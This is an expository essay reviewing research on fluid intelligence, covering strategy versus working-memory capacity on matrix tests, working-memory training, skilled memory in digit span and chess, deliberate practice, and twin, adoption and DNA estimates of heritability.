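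The researchers taught everyone the same method for the puzzle and corrected any move that departed from it. Errors on the puzzle still correlated with errors on Raven's matrices at .77, meaning the two shared 59% of their variance. The students came from two universities and a community college, so their abilities varied widely, which tends to raise correlations. Among the 34 higher scorers, the correlation was .57, or 32% of the variance. Even this lower correlation is hard to attribute to some students knowing a better method, although some may have learned the method more thoroughly than others.

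On Carpenter's account, solving an item requires finding every rule and keeping track of them all, so the chances of success at each step should multiply. Someone with an 80% chance of finding each of three rules and an 80% chance of keeping them all in mind would have a 0.8⁴, or 41%, chance of solving the item. Preuß and Preckel (2025), in *Using Cognitive Diagnostic Models to Evaluate the Two-Process Theory of Matrix Reasoning*, compared a multiplying model with one in which each rule or design feature adds a fixed amount of difficulty. The adding model better reproduced the difficulty of 26 items that they gave to 633 high-ability people. Extra rules do make items harder, but Carpenter's explanation of how may be wrong.

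### Teaching people the rules

If people do badly on reasoning tests because they don't know what kinds of rule to look for, telling them should help. Schneider, Becker and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Teaching the underlying rules of figural matrices in a short video*, first with 112 psychology students and then with 229 trainee teachers. They randomly assigned participants to watch either a video of under 14 minutes that explained the rules or an irrelevant video of about the same length. In both experiments, those who watched the rules video scored at least 1.19 standard deviations higher on a matrix test. A difference of 1.19 would put the average taught student above about 88% of untaught students and would equal about 18 IQ points.

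All the students had taken a different intelligence test before the video. Its scores correlated with matrix scores at about .55 in the first experiment and .40 in the second, so they accounted for about 30% and 16% of the variance in matrix scores. The correlations were about as strong in students who had learned the rules as in those who had not.

The two results are compatible because a correlation does not depend on the average. If the video had added exactly six points to everyone's score, the average would have risen but every correlation would have stayed the same. The video seems to have done something similar, raising the average while leaving the ranking largely unchanged.

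Knowledge of the rules probably explains little of why people who do well on matrices also do well on other intelligence tests. If intelligent people did better on matrices only because they already knew the rules, teaching the rules to everyone would have pushed the correlation with the other test towards zero, which did not happen. Knowing the rules still has a large effect on how many items people solve. A matrix score therefore can't be a direct measure of capacity, since no one's brain becomes much faster or larger in 14 minutes.

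The experiments were too small to rule out a modest fall in the correlation. With about 56 students in a group, a true correlation of .55 could easily be measured as anything from .34 to .71. The students also took the matrices only after the video, so the researchers could not check whether each student's rank stayed the same. Even if the ranks did stay the same, capacity might not be the reason. The more able students may have learned more from the video and kept their lead because they had a better learning algorithm.

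Krautter and colleagues taught 287 volunteers either two easy rules, two difficult ones, all four or none. The median volunteer then applied 88% of the rules correctly after learning no rules or only the easy ones, 92% after learning all four, and 95% after learning only the difficult ones. Learning the difficult rules also improved performance on the easy ones, perhaps because it left people with less to work out. The researchers suspect that those who learned all four paid less attention to the difficult ones. Most volunteers were well educated and did well without help, so lessons on the easy rules might help other people more.

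In a 2015 eye-movement study, Hayes and colleagues also traced gains in matrix scores to refined strategy. Such gains are real, but they may not carry over to other kinds of problem. The same score can therefore mean different things for people with different experience of these puzzles, which makes it harder for employers to compare applicants and for researchers to compare generations.

### Does strategy explain the link with working memory?

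Estimates of the correlation between working memory and intelligence depend on the method. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 86 samples with an average correlation of .48, or 23% of the variance. The correlation is higher when researchers measure each ability by what several tests of it have in common. An analysis of 14 such data sets gave .72, or 52% of the variance, and a reanalysis gave .85, or 72%. But some studies included arithmetic in both the memory tests and the reasoning tests, so part of the correlation could come from skill at arithmetic.

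Hagemann's team tested whether working memory has a causal effect on matrix scores by having sixty participants solve matrices while also doing one of four other tasks. Scores fell when the other task occupied the central executive, the part of working memory that directs attention, and this effect accounted for 15% of the variance in matrix scores. The same tasks accounted for 40% of the variance in scores on working memory tests. People evidently need working memory to solve matrices, but the 15% does not measure how much working memory contributes to the ordinary differences between people, since a more distracting task would have produced a larger figure.

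Perhaps people with more working memory score higher only because they use a better strategy. In the usual statistical model, the total effect of working memory on matrix scores is

c = c′ + ab,

where a is the effect of working memory on strategy, b is the effect of strategy on scores, and c′ is the effect that remains among people who use the same strategy. Gonthier and Thomassin reported in 2015 that strategy fully mediates the link, which means that c′ is close to zero.

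Jastrzębski, Ciechanowska and Chuderski (2018), in *The strong link between fluid intelligence and working memory*, disagree. In two large samples, they found that taking strategy into account did not significantly weaken the link between working memory and fluid intelligence. Their results suggest that good strategies go with fluid intelligence mainly because people with more working memory use them. Their evidence deserves considerable weight because they used several measures of each ability and of strategy.

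Even if Gonthier and Thomassin are right, capacity could still be the underlying cause. Full mediation would mean that working memory affects scores through strategy, and someone with little working memory might be unable to use the better strategy however well they understood it.

### More than a storage limit

The simplest account of how capacity could matter is that people with more working memory reason better because they can keep more rules and partial answers in mind. Psychologists call this the capacity hypothesis. If it is right, working memory should correlate more strongly with success on items with many rules than on simple items.

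Đokić, Koso-Drljević and Bilalić (2024) reviewed the earlier research in *Past reflections, present insights* and found that most studies showed no significant increase in the correlation, although Little and colleagues had reported one in 2014. They then tested 543 people, and the correlation did not rise as they predicted, whether they ranked the items by difficulty or by number of rules.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that reasoning depends only on how many items fit in memory, but weaker evidence against the broader claim that capacity matters. The prediction depends on people approaching hard test items the same way as easy ones, and many switch to elimination. Most people may be guessing on the hardest items, and no ability correlates strongly with guesses. Working memory and reasoning may also correlate because both require attention control, which could help as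 much on items with one rule as on those with four.

### Which strategies can a person afford?

To work out an answer before looking at the options, a person must hold several rules in mind and combine them. In *Intra-individual strategy shifts in Raven's matrices*, the only people who kept doing this late in the test had both a high working memory capacity and a high need for cognition (a liking for effortful thinking). Capacity may therefore determine which strategies people can use, and motivation may affect whether they think the effort is worthwhile.

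In *Strategy use moderates the relation between working memory capacity and fluid intelligence*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2022) used a questionnaire and eye tracking to sort 214 students by their strategy on matrix problems. Working memory accounted for 40% of the variance in matrix scores among students who relied on elimination (r = .63), 29% among those who used a strategy the researchers call isolate-and-eliminate (r = .54), and 7% among those who constructed the answer (r = .27).

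A good strategy may make up for a poor working memory. But the correlation could also be lower because the people who construct answers mostly have plenty of working memory, and so differ less from one another in capacity. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to assign strategies at random.

Teaching people the rules comes closer to such a test, because if working memory mattered only for discovering the rules, teaching them should weaken its link with matrix scores. Preuß and Preckel report that earlier research tends to find that teaching the rules strengthens the link. A plausible reason is that once everyone knows the rules, people differ mainly in how well they keep track of them. This is good evidence that working memory does more than help people discover the rules.

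A learned strategy can also reduce how much working memory a problem requires. Consider the number series 2, 3, 6, 7, 14, 15, 30. The rule is to alternately add one and double, so the next number is 31. A person who writes "+1" and "×2" between the numbers does not have to remember these steps while looking for the pattern. In *How to Get Better*, Schneider and Sparfeldt (2021) showed 58 students a video that taught this way of taking notes, while another 52 watched an irrelevant one. The first group scored 0.48 standard deviations higher on number series and took notes on more of the items.

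The researchers estimate that the extra notes accounted for about 3.4 more correct answers out of 71, with an uncertainty range from almost none to 7. They did not assign note-taking separately from the rest of the lesson, so students who understood more may have written more notes as a result. The example still shows why it is hard to divide a score neatly between strategy and capacity, since students have to learn the notation, but it works by reducing how much they have to hold in memory.

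### Does training working memory raise intelligence?

If working memory limits reasoning, enlarging it should raise fluid intelligence. Many training programmes use the n-back task, in which a person follows a stream of items and responds whenever the current item matches the one n places earlier. The dual version has two streams at once, usually one seen and one heard, and the program raises n as the person improves.

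In 2008 Jaeggi and colleagues reported that people who practised the dual n-back for about 25 minutes a day, over 8 to 19 days, improved on matrix tests. The training accounted for 7% of the variance in scores, and those who trained longer gained more. But the comparison groups did no training, so the trained participants may have tried harder at the second test because they expected to improve.

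Better-controlled experiments did not confirm the result. In one that Hagemann and colleagues describe, people became 44% better at the dual n-back after 20 days, but their matrix scores did not improve relative to the control groups. In another, participants' average scores fell on six of eight fluid intelligence tests after 20 training sessions.

*Can we enhance working memory?* (Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene, 2024) pooled studies of computerised training in healthy young and middle-aged adults. Training improved performance by 1.14 standard deviations on tasks very similar to those practised, but by only 0.18 on other working memory tasks. In 33 comparisons with 2,729 participants, the effect on fluid intelligence was 0.007 standard deviations, or about a tenth of an IQ point. Fluid intelligence did not rise more in studies where working memory improved more.

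*The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for one type of training. Training on updating tasks such as the n-back, in which people continually replace what they are holding in mind, improved abilities outside working memory, including intelligence, by an average of 0.12 standard deviations. Training on span tasks, in which people recall a list after a short delay, improved them by 0.008 standard deviations. The difference between the two was not statistically significant (p = .076).

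An effect of 0.12 would amount to less than two IQ points, and even that may come from people's expectations. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, also found an effect of 0.12 when they looked at how working memory training changed adults' performance on tasks unlike the training. The effect fell to zero when they corrected for selective publication and included only studies with active control groups, which did another activity and so had similar reasons to expect improvement. Fu and colleagues did not restrict their analysis to such studies.

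The best evidence suggests that practising memory tasks does not make healthy adults noticeably better at reasoning. This counts only weakly against the capacity account, because the training programmes studied so far have not, on average, produced a large increase in working memory. Even if the whole average correlation of .48 between working memory and intelligence were causal, an improvement of 0.18 standard deviations in working memory would raise intelligence by only about 0.09 standard deviations, or 1.3 IQ points. The analysis by Rodas and colleagues cannot rule out an effect that small. A large increase in working memory might still raise intelligence.

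## Can training give ordinary people exceptional abilities?

Practice raised one student's score on a standard memory test more than tenfold. Steve Faloon, a Carnegie Mellon undergraduate with average memory and intelligence for a student, could at first repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, which is normal. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79, as Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) report in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*. Psychologists had long used this test to measure short-term memory, so practice seemed to have removed one of the basic limits on human thought.

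### How Faloon did it

The psychologists William Chase and Anders Ericsson planned to train Faloon for a couple of weeks but continued for two years. An experimenter read out random digits at one a second and Faloon repeated them in order. If he got a list right, the next one was one digit longer, and if he didn't, it was one digit shorter. After each list he described what he had been thinking.

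For four days Faloon mostly repeated the digits to himself, as nearly everyone does. He reached eight or nine and told the researchers he could not improve further. On the fifth day his span jumped past ten. He was a very good distance runner and had started to hear groups of digits as running times.

The string 3 4 9 2 1 9 4 3 8 9 6 combines three examples from Chase and Ericsson (1980), *Skilled Memory*. Faloon decided before each list how he would divide it, and here the groups are four, four and three digits. He coded 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile, and 1943 as near the end of the Second World War. Since 896 can't be a running time (no time has 96 seconds), he coded it as a very old man, aged 89.6. This turned eleven meaningless digits into three meaningful chunks. To recall the list, he thought of each chunk in turn and converted it back into digits.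 The label alone isn't enough, because "near the end of the war" could also mean 1944. Chase and Ericsson think it narrows the search to a memory of the exact digits.

They tested whether the running times mattered by choosing the digits themselves. When they gave him lists with no possible running times, his span fell by about 20%, from 16 digits to 13. When every group of digits could be a running time, it rose by 27%, from 15 to between 19 and 20.

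Chunks alone can't explain a span of 80, however. Someone who could keep seven groups of four digits in order would reach 28, and Chase and Ericsson think three or four groups is more realistic. Faloon got stuck near that point. He could manage three groups of four, plus six digits that he kept repeating to himself, before he began to confuse the order of the groups. He solved this by combining the groups into larger groups. If a person can keep four things in order at each level, a hierarchy with L levels has room for 4ᴸ groups, which is 4 with one level, 16 with two and 64 with three. Faloon eventually divided 80 digits into 22 groups, using at least three levels.

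Chase and Ericsson call this hierarchy a retrieval structure, and it is like a filing system that Faloon had memorised while it was still empty. Another volunteer practised for about 100 hours without a retrieval structure. She turned digits into dates and times, so that 9365342 became 3:42 p.m. on 3 September 1965, and at first she improved as quickly as Faloon. She stopped improving at about 18 digits, or four groups, and eventually quit.

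Faloon had essentially finished both his codes and his hierarchy within 100 hours, but his span kept rising for another 150. Chase and Ericsson attribute the later gains to speed. After about 50 hours, he couldn't code digits that came at three a second, and his span at that rate fell back to eight or nine. After 250 hours, he could repeat about 11 digits at the fastest rates, around five a second. His pauses between groups also became much shorter when he controlled the pace himself. Still, the researchers had less evidence for this part of their explanation than for the other two.

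Chase and Ericsson's skilled memory theory combines the meaningful codes, the retrieval structure and the gain in speed. Its central claim is that experts store information in long-term memory almost as quickly as other people store it in short-term memory. After an hour of digit lists, most people remember virtually nothing, but Faloon could eventually recall over 90% of the digits. When he had to recite the alphabet for 20 seconds before repeating a list, he forgot little except the last group of digits, which he had been saying to himself.

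### Did his working memory grow?

After Faloon had practiced with digits for three months, the researchers tested him with consonants. His span was only about six, an ordinary result for a student, because he couldn't code letters as running times the way he did digits. Even with digits, he never coded more than five as one unit or put more than four groups in a cluster. We would expect this if his short-term memory still held only three or four units and he had learned to use them better.

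The skill did extend a little beyond digits. Chase and Ericsson (1982) mention in *Skill and Working Memory* that Faloon once recalled 14 names perfectly by placing them in his retrieval structure. His digit codes were no help with letters, but he had little practice with letters and might have invented new codes for them in time.

A second runner, Dario Donatelli, learned Faloon's system and reached 68 digits after 286 sessions, compared with Faloon's best of 82. This shows that Faloon was not unique in being able to develop such a memory. But both men already knew an unusual number of running times, and a fairer test would teach participants that knowledge as well as the method.

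Kliegl, Smith and colleagues (1987) trained two students in Berlin to memorize digits in *Mnemonic Training for the Acquisition of Skilled Digit Memory*. One of them learned the dates of 100 historical events, so that 492 stood for 1492 and Columbus. He then imagined each event at one of 30 Berlin landmarks, which he visited in a fixed order in his mind. This is the method of loci, an ancient Greek technique. On his first attempt to combine the two, he got 72 of 75 digits right, but he had no time limit and took about 23 seconds per digit in the early trials.

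After 86 sessions he could recall 90 digits at one a second, but only when each group of three digits formed one of the 25 dates for which he had prepared images. A random choice among 25 dates carries log₂ 25, or about 4.6, bits of information, while three random digits carry about 10. His 90 digits therefore held as much information as about 42 random ones. On an ordinary digit-span test, his score rose only from 7 to 10.

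The other student learned a noun for each pair of digits from 00 to 99, which let him code any list. He recalled 80 random digits at five seconds each, but when they came every two seconds he averaged fewer than six pairs. People can learn such a method from a teacher in a few sessions, but they evidently need practice to use it quickly.

### Memory champions

Faloon's 82 digits no longer look remarkable. *An introduction to memory competitions, records and techniques* (Wiederhold, 2025) lists the record for digits heard at one a second as 456. The record for memorising a shuffled pack of cards fell from two minutes in 1993 to 12.74 seconds in 2018. Human brains can't have changed enough in 25 years to explain that improvement. Competitors now have better techniques, train on computers and know what scores are possible.

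World memory champions all credit training rather than talent. That is weak evidence on its own, because people with poor memories may try the sport and give up. But several champions won within two years of starting to compete, and one of them practised about three hours a day for five months.

Goldman's *Memorization tool bulks up brain's internal connections, scientists say* describes a 2017 study in which the neuroscientist Martin Dresler and his colleagues compared some of the world's best memory athletes with untrained people of similar age and intelligence. Twenty minutes after studying 72 words, 17 athletes recalled nearly 71 on average, and the untrained people recalled about 40. The athletes said their skill did not carry over into the rest of their lives, and that they lost their car keys as often as anyone else.

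Dresler's team then divided 51 people with no such training into three groups. One practised the method of loci every day for six weeks, another did working-memory training, and the third did no training. At the start, they recalled 26 to 30 words. Neuroscience News' *Memory Brain Hack* reports gains of 35 words for the method of loci, 11 for working-memory training and 7 for no training. Some of the improvement came from taking the test again, so the method itself added roughly 24 to 28 words. Most of the benefit remained four months later.

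Scans showed that the trained group's brain activity had become coordinated more like the athletes'. The people whose patterns changed most also tended to improve most. Scientific American's *Don't Forget* adds that the trainees' brains showed no structural changes. This fits the idea that they had learned to use the same brain differently, although a small group and six weeks might not be enough to reveal a modest physical change. However, a review of the technique, Ondřej (2025), *The method of loci in the context of psychological research*, cites structural changes after training. It also finds that the method beats simple repetition by 0.88 standard deviations, but rates the evidence as low to very low in quality. Few of the experiments were rigorous, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

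### Why chess masters remember the board

Unlike memory athletes, chess players don't train to memorise things for their own sake, yet strong players develop an extraordinary memory for chess. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot showed players a position for five to ten seconds. Chase and Ericsson recount that masters could reproduce almost all of it, while novices could place only three or four pieces.

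In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon tested whether chess masters simply have better memories. They arranged the pieces at random, and the masters recalled the positions as badly as everyone else. Chase and Simon concluded that a master sees familiar patterns of pieces where a novice sees separate pieces. Both can hold only about seven items in short-term memory, but each of the master's items is a whole pattern.

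An experiment with other board games supports the same conclusion without comparing different people. Eisenstadt and Kareev taught volunteers go and gomoku, which use the same board and stones but have different aims. They showed each volunteer one position twice, once as go and once as gomoku, rotating it and swapping the colours between viewings so that nobody would recognise it. Although their memory capacity was the same both times, people remembered nearly twice as many of the stones that mattered in the game they believed they were looking at.

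Later work changed the explanation more than the findings. Chase and Simon had been puzzled that masters recalled more patterns than short-term memory should be able to hold. Neil Charness then found that tasks designed to disrupt short-term memory did not erase players' memory of the positions, so players must already have stored them in long-term memory, as Faloon did with his digits. Richman (1995) revised the chunking theory in a computer model, EPAM IV, that also reproduces how an expert recalls long strings of digits. In 1996 Fernand Gobet and Simon pooled the experiments with random positions and found that stronger players do remember these slightly better. This is probably because a few familiar patterns turn up even on a random board.

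### How much of skill is practice?

None of this shows that everyone could become a chess master or a concert violinist, though Ericsson came close to claiming it. In *The Role of Deliberate Practice* (1993), he and his colleagues Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer argued that expert performance mostly reflects deliberate practice, meaning structured activities designed to improve it. They asked violinists how much they had practised in each year of their lives. By age 20, the best group had practised for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good group for about 7,800 and the least accomplished for about 4,600. The journalist Malcolm Gladwell turned this into the "10,000-hour rule".

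Practice and talent are hard to separate in such data. Children who improve quickly may enjoy practising more and get better teachers, so hours of practice could be partly a result of ability.

Even if we ignore that problem, practice leaves most of the variation in performance unexplained. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald's *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (2014) pooled 88 studies with 11,135 participants. The average correlation between practice and performance was .35, which means practice explained 12% of the variance. It explained 26% in games, 21% in music, 18% in sports, 4% in education and under 1% in the professions. A later correction changed these figures by at most about two percentage points. Practice mattered most in predictable activities such as running (24%) and least in unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency (4%).

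Chess players also differ widely in how much practice they need. Macnamara's team cite a study in which some players became masters after about 3,000 hours of deliberate practice and others needed more than 23,000. Better teaching, an earlier start or a better learning algorithm might account for part of that gap.

In 2019 Brooke Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the violin study, this time with interviewers who did not know which group each violinist belonged to. The least accomplished group had again practised less than the others, but the best violinists had not practised significantly more than the good ones. Practice explained about 26% of the variance in performance, which is substantial but much less than in the original study.

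Ericsson and Kyle Harwell replied in the same year that the 2014 meta-analysis had counted many activities that were not deliberate practice. In their view, deliberate practice requires a teacher who sets goals for the individual student, designs exercises to reach them and gives feedback. The complaint is reasonable, since the meta-analysis included any activity "interpretable as deliberate practice". When Ericsson and Harwell kept only the studies they thought suitable, practice explained 29% of the variance, and 61% after they corrected for measurement error.

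The size of that correction deserves attention. People can't remember exactly how much they practised as children, and errors of this kind weaken correlations. Macnamara (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, accepts that they account for some of the unexplained variance. The usual correction is

r²(corrected) = r² / (Rₚ × Rₛ),

where Rₚ and Rₛ are the reliabilities of the measures of practice and skill, and 1 means no random error. To get from 29% to 61%, the two reliabilities have to multiply to about 0.48, which means about 0.69 each. If they were 0.8 each, the corrected share would be 45%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how badly people remember their own practice. The narrower definition doesn't rescue the original claim either. Macnamara and Maitra had also measured practice that a teacher designed, and it explained no more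 of the variance than practising alone.

Both sides' percentages describe differences among people who mostly play the instrument or sport already. If the samples had included many people who had never picked up a violin, practice would have explained far more of the difference. Nobody becomes a violinist without practice, however talented they are, but two people who practise for the same time can reach very different levels of skill.

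Intelligence explains some of the rest, at least in chess. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues pooled the research in 2016 and found a correlation of about .24 between chess skill and fluid intelligence, or 6% of the variance. The correlation was .32 in young players (10%) and only .11 in adults (1%). Intelligence may help people learn the game but matter less once they have stored thousands of patterns. But the adults in such studies are often strong players, and if the less able have already given up, the correlation will shrink even though intelligence still matters.

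### Enormous gains, narrow transfer

The evidence for learned strategy is very strong for particular skills. Faloon's digit span grew more than tenfold while his capacity, as far as anyone could measure, stayed the same. Other people learned similar methods from a teacher. Among healthy adults, no difference in speed, brain size or working memory produces nearly as large an effect on a single task.

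The same experiments show why the gains don't spread. Faloon relied on running times to remember digits, and a chess master needs positions that resemble real games. Acquired skills can get around the limits of working memory, as Ericsson and Charness (1994) argue in *Expert Performance*, but these skills draw on knowledge of a particular kind of material, and the old limit returns where that knowledge doesn't apply. Children who trained for 22 days on a digit mnemonic also showed only limited generalisation, according to *Mnemonic-trained brain tuning to a regular odd-even pattern subserves digit memory*. Tests of fluid intelligence are meant to use problems for which people have no such knowledge, and working-memory training has done little to raise scores on them.

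Narrow skills also can't easily produce a general factor of intelligence (g). If one person practises memorising digits, another chess and a third the violin, they will excel at different things, and there is no reason why the one who is best at digits should also have the largest vocabulary. Learned strategies could explain g only if they were much broader than these skills.

A defender of learned strategy could reply that 230 hours of practice with digits is very different from twelve years of school. Reading, arithmetic and the habit of looking for abstract rules are useful almost everywhere, so children who learn them well might score higher on every test. The experiments on memory and chess don't rule this out, because nobody in them was trying to teach anything so broad. But they are a good reason to be careful with stories about prodigies. Anyone who had watched Faloon repeat 80 digits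 without hearing about the running times would probably have concluded that he was born with an extraordinary brain.

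## Is genius inherited or made?

In 1869 the English scientist Francis Galton published *Hereditary Genius*. He traced the relatives of judges, statesmen, scientists and poets to see how many had also become famous. No good test of intelligence existed, so he judged ability by reputation. Shakeshaft, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2015), in *Thinking positively*, give his standards: about 250 people in a million counted as "eminent" and one in a million as "illustrious". For every 100 families, he counted 31 eminent fathers and 48 eminent sons, but only 17 eminent grandfathers and 14 eminent grandsons. Galton concluded that people inherit exceptional ability.

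A judge's son also inherits his father's friends, money and schooling. The Swiss botanist Alphonse de Candolle replied to Galton in 1873 with a study of scientists elected to foreign academies. Small, tolerant countries with good schools, such as his own, had produced far more of them than their populations would suggest. Candolle, himself the son of a famous botanist, did not deny that heredity mattered, but he thought that a country's institutions largely decided whether its talented people became scientists.

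Galton and Candolle disagreed about where ability comes from, a question people often confuse with what ability consists of. Genes can make a child more curious or persistent, or give the child a better learning algorithm, and hunger or lead exposure can reduce a child's hardware capacity. Proving that genius is inherited, or that the environment creates it, would therefore not settle whether it is hardware or learned strategy.

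### What twins show

Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose that genes account for a share A of the variance in a trait, the home that twins share for C, and everything else, including errors of measurement, for E. The two correlations should then be

r(identical) = A + C and r(fraternal) = A/2 + C.

*Heritability* (2026) describes Falconer's formula as the typical measure of heritability in twin studies. The formula doubles the difference between the correlations for identical and fraternal twins: A = 2 × [r(identical) − r(fraternal)].

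Shakeshaft's team studied more than 6,000 pairs of twins among the 3 million 18-year-old men Sweden tested for military service between 1968 and 2010. Intelligence scores correlated at 0.80 in identical twins and 0.51 in fraternal twins. Doubling the difference between these correlations gives an estimate that genetic differences account for 58% of the variation in scores, which leaves 22% for the shared home and 20% for everything else.

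The researchers then looked at men in the top 5%, who averaged 1.98 standard deviations above the mean, or an IQ of about 130. Their identical twins averaged about 121, their fraternal twins 114 and their other brothers 112. Identical twins had 70% of the top scorers' advantage and fraternal twins had 48%. Doubling the difference between those percentages gives an estimate of the genetic share of the advantage, 0.44. A fuller model gives 0.40 (uncertainty range 0.28 to 0.52), so genes seem to explain a little under half of the gap between these men and the average. An earlier study, *A Twin Study of the Genetics of High Cognitive Ability* (Haworth, Wright and colleagues, 2009), pooled 11,000 twin pairs from four countries and estimated heritability at 0.50 for the top 15% and 0.55 for everyone.

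Shakeshaft's team concludes that high intelligence is the upper end of ordinary variation and involves the same genes. The evidence supports this well for the most intelligent one in 20 people. But Galton's eminent people were one in 4,000, and the team estimates that finding even 200 pairs of twins at that level would require a population of 80 million.

Twin studies also assume that parents, teachers and friends don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect intelligence. If they do, the formula counts some of the environment's effect as genetic. But the formula also underestimates genetic influence, because the intelligence of husbands and wives has a correlation of about 0.40, so fraternal twins share more of the relevant genes than it assumes.

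Adoption studies also help separate the effects of genes and home. Unrelated children who grow up in the same home have somewhat similar IQs when young but hardly any similarity in IQ as adults, which suggests that the home affects IQ less as people age. PsyPost's *Groundbreaking study reveals the impact of genetics on IQ scores over time* describes a consistent result from a small group of identical Chinese twins who grew up apart. Their IQ correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.81 as they got older.

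But adoption can also raise IQ. In 436 Swedish families, biological parents raised at least one brother and adoptive parents, who were usually better educated, raised another. At about 18, the adopted brothers scored roughly four points higher. In the University of Virginia's *IQ of Children in Better-Educated Households is Higher, Study Indicates*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer contrasts this lasting gain with the gains from short programmes, which fade when the programmes end. The two findings are compatible because a good home can raise the scores of everyone who grows up in it without making them more alike than their genes do.

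### What DNA adds

Geneticists can now estimate heritability without studying twins. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, examined the complete genomes of 347,630 unrelated people in the UK Biobank, a British health database. By chance, some pairs of strangers are slightly more alike genetically than others. If the more similar pairs also tend to have more similar scores, DNA probably accounts for some of the variation in scores.

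By this method, genes accounted for 33% of the variance in fluid intelligence. When the same team compared relatives in the same database, they got 41%, which was not significantly different. Both figures are lower than the 50% to 80% that *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* cites from twin and adoption studies.

Each side in the long dispute about this gap has claimed the new study as a victory, as *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* argues against twin studies. It compares three DNA-based methods, each in a different population. Averaged over many traits, all three put heritability at about 30%, while twin studies of similar traits put it at 50% to 60%. Very rare variants added almost nothing, so the essay concludes that twin studies have mistaken environmental influences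 for genetic ones.

That is good evidence about the average trait, but most of the traits were physical, such as cholesterol and blood counts, and intelligence is harder to measure. The UK Biobank test has only 13 questions, and when people take it twice, their scores correlate at about 0.6. If 40% of the variance is noise, genes cannot explain that part, so the 33% they do explain is about 55% of the remaining variance. The Swedish tests were much more reliable, so the same correction would raise their estimate less, from 58% to about 70%. The correction shrinks the gap between the two estimates from 25 points to about 15, so much of the original gap seems to come from the shortness of the UK Biobank test.

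The DNA estimate could also be too high, because families with similar ancestry tend to live in the same places, and places differ in their schools and jobs. The uncorrected estimates for fluid intelligence and education were between 48% and 61%. Correcting for ancestry and birthplace lowered them to between 32% and 34% but hardly changed the estimate for height. Nobody knows whether this correction is too small, too large or about right.

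Comparing siblings avoids this problem, since they have the same parents and usually the same home. Each child inherits a random selection of each parent's genes, which King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* calls the "Mendelian lottery". Polygenic scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants, predict up to 11% of the variance in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities* tested these scores on 3,306 pairs of fraternal twins and found that about half of their predictive power came from differences between families. The other half came from differences between siblings, which is strong evidence that DNA itself affects ability, because family income can't affect which of the parents' genes a child inherits.

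Sibling comparisons are not yet precise enough to show how large the total genetic effect is. One analysis of about 80,000 sibling pairs estimated the heritability of education at 7.6%, but given the margin of error, the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 25%. On present evidence, the heritability of intelligence in rich countries is probably between about a third and two-thirds.

Heritability also varies with people's circumstances. If every child had the same food, schools and medical care, a larger share of the remaining differences would be genetic, so heritability would rise. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* cites evidence that heritability is lower among poorer families, perhaps because bad conditions keep some children from developing abilities their genes would otherwise support.

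### Identical twins who grew up apart

Identical twins raised apart should give the cleanest evidence, since they have the same genes but grew up in different families. In 1990 the psychologist Thomas Bouchard and his colleagues in Minnesota concluded from the similarity of such twins' IQs that genes account for about 70% of the variance in IQ.

Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart IQ*, objects that the 1990 report left out the study's control group, fraternal twins who had also grown up apart. When their results later appeared, their IQ correlation did not differ significantly from that of the identical twins. The omission is a serious fault, although a comparison of such small groups could easily miss a real difference. In his reply, Bouchard (2023) argues that breeding experiments with animals give us overwhelming reason to expect that genes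 affect human behaviour too. He is right, but those experiments don't show how much genes affect IQ.

Few of these twins lived entirely separate lives. In *Twins reared apart do not exist*, Bessis points out that the Minnesota twins were separated at five months old on average, and that some pairs in an earlier British study were separated as late as age nine. All of them had shared a womb. Their adoptive homes were also often similar, so differences in environment had less chance to make them differ.

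In *IQ differences of identical twins reared apart are significantly influenced by educational differences*, Horvath and Fabricant (2025) found published individual IQ scores and life histories for 87 pairs of twins and sorted the pairs by how much their schooling differed. Petrova (2025) gives the size of each group in *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling*.

| Schooling | Pairs | Average IQ gap | Correlation |
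|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | 52 | 5.8 | 0.87 |
| Somewhat different | 25 | 12.1 | 0.80 |
| Very different | 10 | 15.1 | 0.56 |

Two random strangers differ by about 17 points, so twins with very different schooling were almost as far apart as strangers. But there were only ten such pairs, and the cleverer twin may have stayed at school longer for that reason. The middle row is also odd, because with the usual standard deviation of 15, a correlation of 0.80 goes with an average gap of about 7.6 points. A gap of 12.1 requires a standard deviation of about 24, so these 25 pairs were an unusual mixture of people, or took tests with very different scales.

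Even identical twins with no such history can differ a good deal. *Genome-Wide DNA Methylation and Gene Expression Analyses of Monozygotic Twins* selected, from 240 Japanese pairs, 17 whose scores differed by at least 15 points. Some of that difference is luck on the day of the test, but a genome evidently doesn't fix a person's score.

### Schooling, rising scores and early deprivation

Better evidence on schooling comes from people whose extra education had little to do with their ability. When a government raises the school-leaving age, for example, pupils just young enough to be affected have to stay on whatever their ability. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, 2018) pooled 42 data sets with over 600,000 people. An extra year of education raised IQ by about two points in studies of such policy changes, about one point in studies that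 controlled for earlier test scores, and about five points in studies of children born just before or after the cut-off date for starting school.

A few IQ points a year could add up to a large effect over a whole education, though nobody knows whether each year adds as much as the last. It is also unclear how general the gain is, though an earlier analysis by Ritchie and others suggested that education improves particular skills more than the general factor. *Schooling impacts IQ* notes that large programmes meant to raise children's IQs have had surprisingly little reliable success, so educators still don't know which features of school raise IQ.

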